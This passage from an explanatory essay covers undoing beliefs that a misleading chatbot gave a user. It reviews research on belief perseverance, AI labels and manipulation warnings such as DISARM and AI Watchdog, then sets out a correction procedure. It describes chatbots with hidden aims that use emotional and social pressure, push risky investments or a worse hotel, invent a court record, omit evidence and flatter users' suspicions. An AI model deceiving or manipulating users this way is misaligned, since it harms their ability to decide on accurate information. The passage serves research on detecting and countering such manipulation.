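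The writing assistant influenced people more than a list of its arguments did. The best explanation is that people are more attached to arguments they have helped to write. This is consistent with the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, where people seemed to be more influenced by an answer falsely presented as their own if they had explained it.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or have the arguments they wrote freshest in mind. All three explanations are harder to apply to the people who accepted no suggestions, unless reading the suggestions also changed what they wrote.

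The experiments also differed in their topics, AI models and warnings, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test the explanations directly by having some people read an AI's arguments and others write about the same topics with its help. They would then randomly assign each person to get no correction, a general notice or a detailed rebuttal. Until someone does this, Ana's helper should ask whether she used the chatbot to write letters or posts about the water company, since she may find those arguments harder to give up.

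### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists found long before chatbots that a belief can survive after people learn that its original basis was false. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students the unfamiliar task of distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them false feedback that they had done well or badly. The researchers then explained that they had decided the scores in advance, at random.

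The students understood and accepted this explanation, but the false scores still affected how they rated their ability. In the second experiment, other students watched the task and the explanation, and their impressions of the person doing the task also persisted.

A student with a high score may have remembered times when she understood a friend's feelings. Those memories would still seem like evidence of her ability after she learned that the score was meaningless. Ross and colleagues therefore also explained to students how first impressions can persist, which they called process debriefing. This generally removed the students' mistaken views of themselves. The two experiments had only 204 participants, all female school or university students, and a belief about a water company may not change in the same way as a belief about one's own ability.

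Research on the "continued influence effect" shows that people may keep using information after accepting that it was wrong. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still relied on the paint and gas to explain the fire. A correction worked better when it also supplied another cause, such as arson.

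Ana might likewise accept that the court record was fake and still suspect the company, because she now remembers other things as signs of a cover-up. Her helper would need to ask which of those things still convince her without the record. Her tap water did turn brown in March, so she also needs the best available explanation for that. If nobody knows the cause, the helper should say so.

### Labels on AI-generated text

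A simpler proposal is to label text that an AI wrote. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed each person an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

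The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Most people believed the labels, but the AI label made almost no difference to their effect compared with no label (0.1 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages and chose policies on which few people had firm views. They also called the AI an expert, which may have offset some of the distrust a plainer label would cause. The data are from 2024, and reactions to AI may have changed since.

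Labels have had more effect on other material. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes research in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This difference makes sense because an AI-generated image isn't photographic evidence of what it shows, but an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

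Labeling a chatbot as AI adds little because users already know they are talking to an AI. Orchinik and Rand warned people that the AI might be trying to change their minds, which is less obvious.

### Warnings during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested warnings that appear while a chatbot is trying to manipulate someone. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. About half used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a tagged reply to see the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden aim it served.

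People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The researchers tested all the parts of the interface together, so the initial warning alone might have caused much of the reduction.

Before writing each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden aim to use, and the DISARM interface took its labels from that plan instead of detecting the manipulation itself. The researchers had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when labelling 100 replies, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them. The 78% therefore comes from warnings based on the chatbot's plan, which Ana couldn't get from a company that wanted to hide its chatbot's purpose.

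*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested warnings from a classifier that had no access to the chatbot's instructions. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics in 10 of its 28 replies. When the classifier detected one of these tactics, a cartoon dog barked and asked the user to think again. People who could dismiss this warning followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% for people without warnings. The chatbot promoted one hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. Half of the people without warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings.

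The other versions reduced the figure less. Requiring people to write a reply to each warning reduced it to 63.0%, and teaching people about the tactics beforehand reduced it to about 60%. Neither reduction was statistically significant. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that these versions are really worse.

The dismissible warnings changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Participants were also no more likely to report afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative.

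About a third of the alarms this group saw were false, judged against the researchers' script. The classifier caught 87% of the scripted manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 23% of the others. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative, which might be closer to ordinary use, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The experiment also had no group that received warnings at random, so the alarms may have worked partly by making people more cautious about everything the chatbot suggested.

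### Whether people also distrust good advice

A warning could do harm if it led people to reject accurate advice. The DISARM experiment can't show whether its warnings would do this, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. People who saw the warnings considered the chatbot less ethical and reliable and were less willing to follow its advice, which was a reasonable response to manipulation.

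Trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers told all participants about the manipulation. On one of the four questions, whether AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, it fell further among people who had used DISARM. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust. They estimated a fall of 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7.

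But people can say that they trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a particular piece of good advice. Orchinik and Rand say that future research needs to test their warning on beneficial persuasion. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI that argued against conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by about 12 points. A warning that halved every chatbot's influence would also lose about 6 points of that benefit. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot, with or without the same warning. A good warning would make people reject more of the bad advice without rejecting much more of the good advice.

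### A correction procedure for Ana

Suppose that the logs show that Ana's chatbot invented a court record, left out the company's good test results and praised her suspicions. If she agrees to a correction, she and a helper could take these steps:

1. **Record her current view.** Ana rates the contamination claim and her control topics on several days and writes down her reasons, as she did for her baseline. Nobody has tested this as part of a correction.
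2. **Check the logs.** The helper lists the chatbot's false claims, its misleading true ones and the important facts it left out, and checks them against sources outside the chatbot. The AI that corrected people in the conspiracy experiments also worked from a full transcript, but no experiment has compared corrections with and without one.
3. **Explain what the chatbot did.** The helper shows Ana the invented record and the result of a search for it. A general notice of bias failed in the writing experiment. For factual beliefs like this one, researchers have tested a notice only together with a rebuttal.
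4. **Answer each point.** The helper gives Ana accurate evidence on each claim, supplies the missing test results and offers another explanation for the brown water if there is a good one. Costello and colleagues tested detailed rebuttal immediately after a conversation, but not after two months. Research on corrected news reports supports giving another explanation.
5. **Review her own reasons.** The helper explains that beliefs can outlast their evidence, and Ana crosses out any reasons that depended on the fake record. Ross and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on students' views of their own ability, but not on beliefs that came from an AI.
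6. **Rewrite anything she wrote with the chatbot.** If it helped her write a letter to the company, she writes a new one without AI that includes the best evidence on both sides. This is untested, and could backfire if she uses it to rehearse her old arguments.
7. **Prepare for the next conversation.** Ana reads a short warning before using a chatbot again, and asks it for sources and for the other side. Experiments support the warning for a single conversation, but nobody knows whether it still works after she has read it fifty times.
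8. **Measure again.** She repeats her ratings over the following days, and again after one month and six months. None of these experiments followed people for that long after correcting a belief that an AI had given them.

Either a person or an AI could give the correction. The review of health misinformation describes an experiment with 554 people in which AI conversations reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and colleagues cite research on conversations in which labeling the source as human or AI made no significant difference. Ana now has reason to distrust chatbots, so she may prefer a person. If she chooses an AI, it should come from a different company, and the helper should check its claims too.

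Correcting one false belief won't necessarily help a person recognise the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged news items and discussed them with an AI over a month. The conversations reduced belief in false items but didn't make people better at spotting them on their own.

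The correction should aim for a level of confidence that Ana can support with accurate evidence, even if it isn't her original 40. If the company's records show a serious breach, she might reasonably end up at 80. Her attitude to a city takeover may or may not change with her belief, and the helper shouldn't treat that attitude or her values as further errors to fix.

If a chatbot has misled a user on several subjects and none is urgent, she could pick one at random to correct first and leave the others for a few weeks. If her confidence in the chatbot's claims then fell more on the corrected subject than on the others, that would suggest the correction had worked. A similar fall on all of them would suggest that the chatbot's influence was fading anyway.
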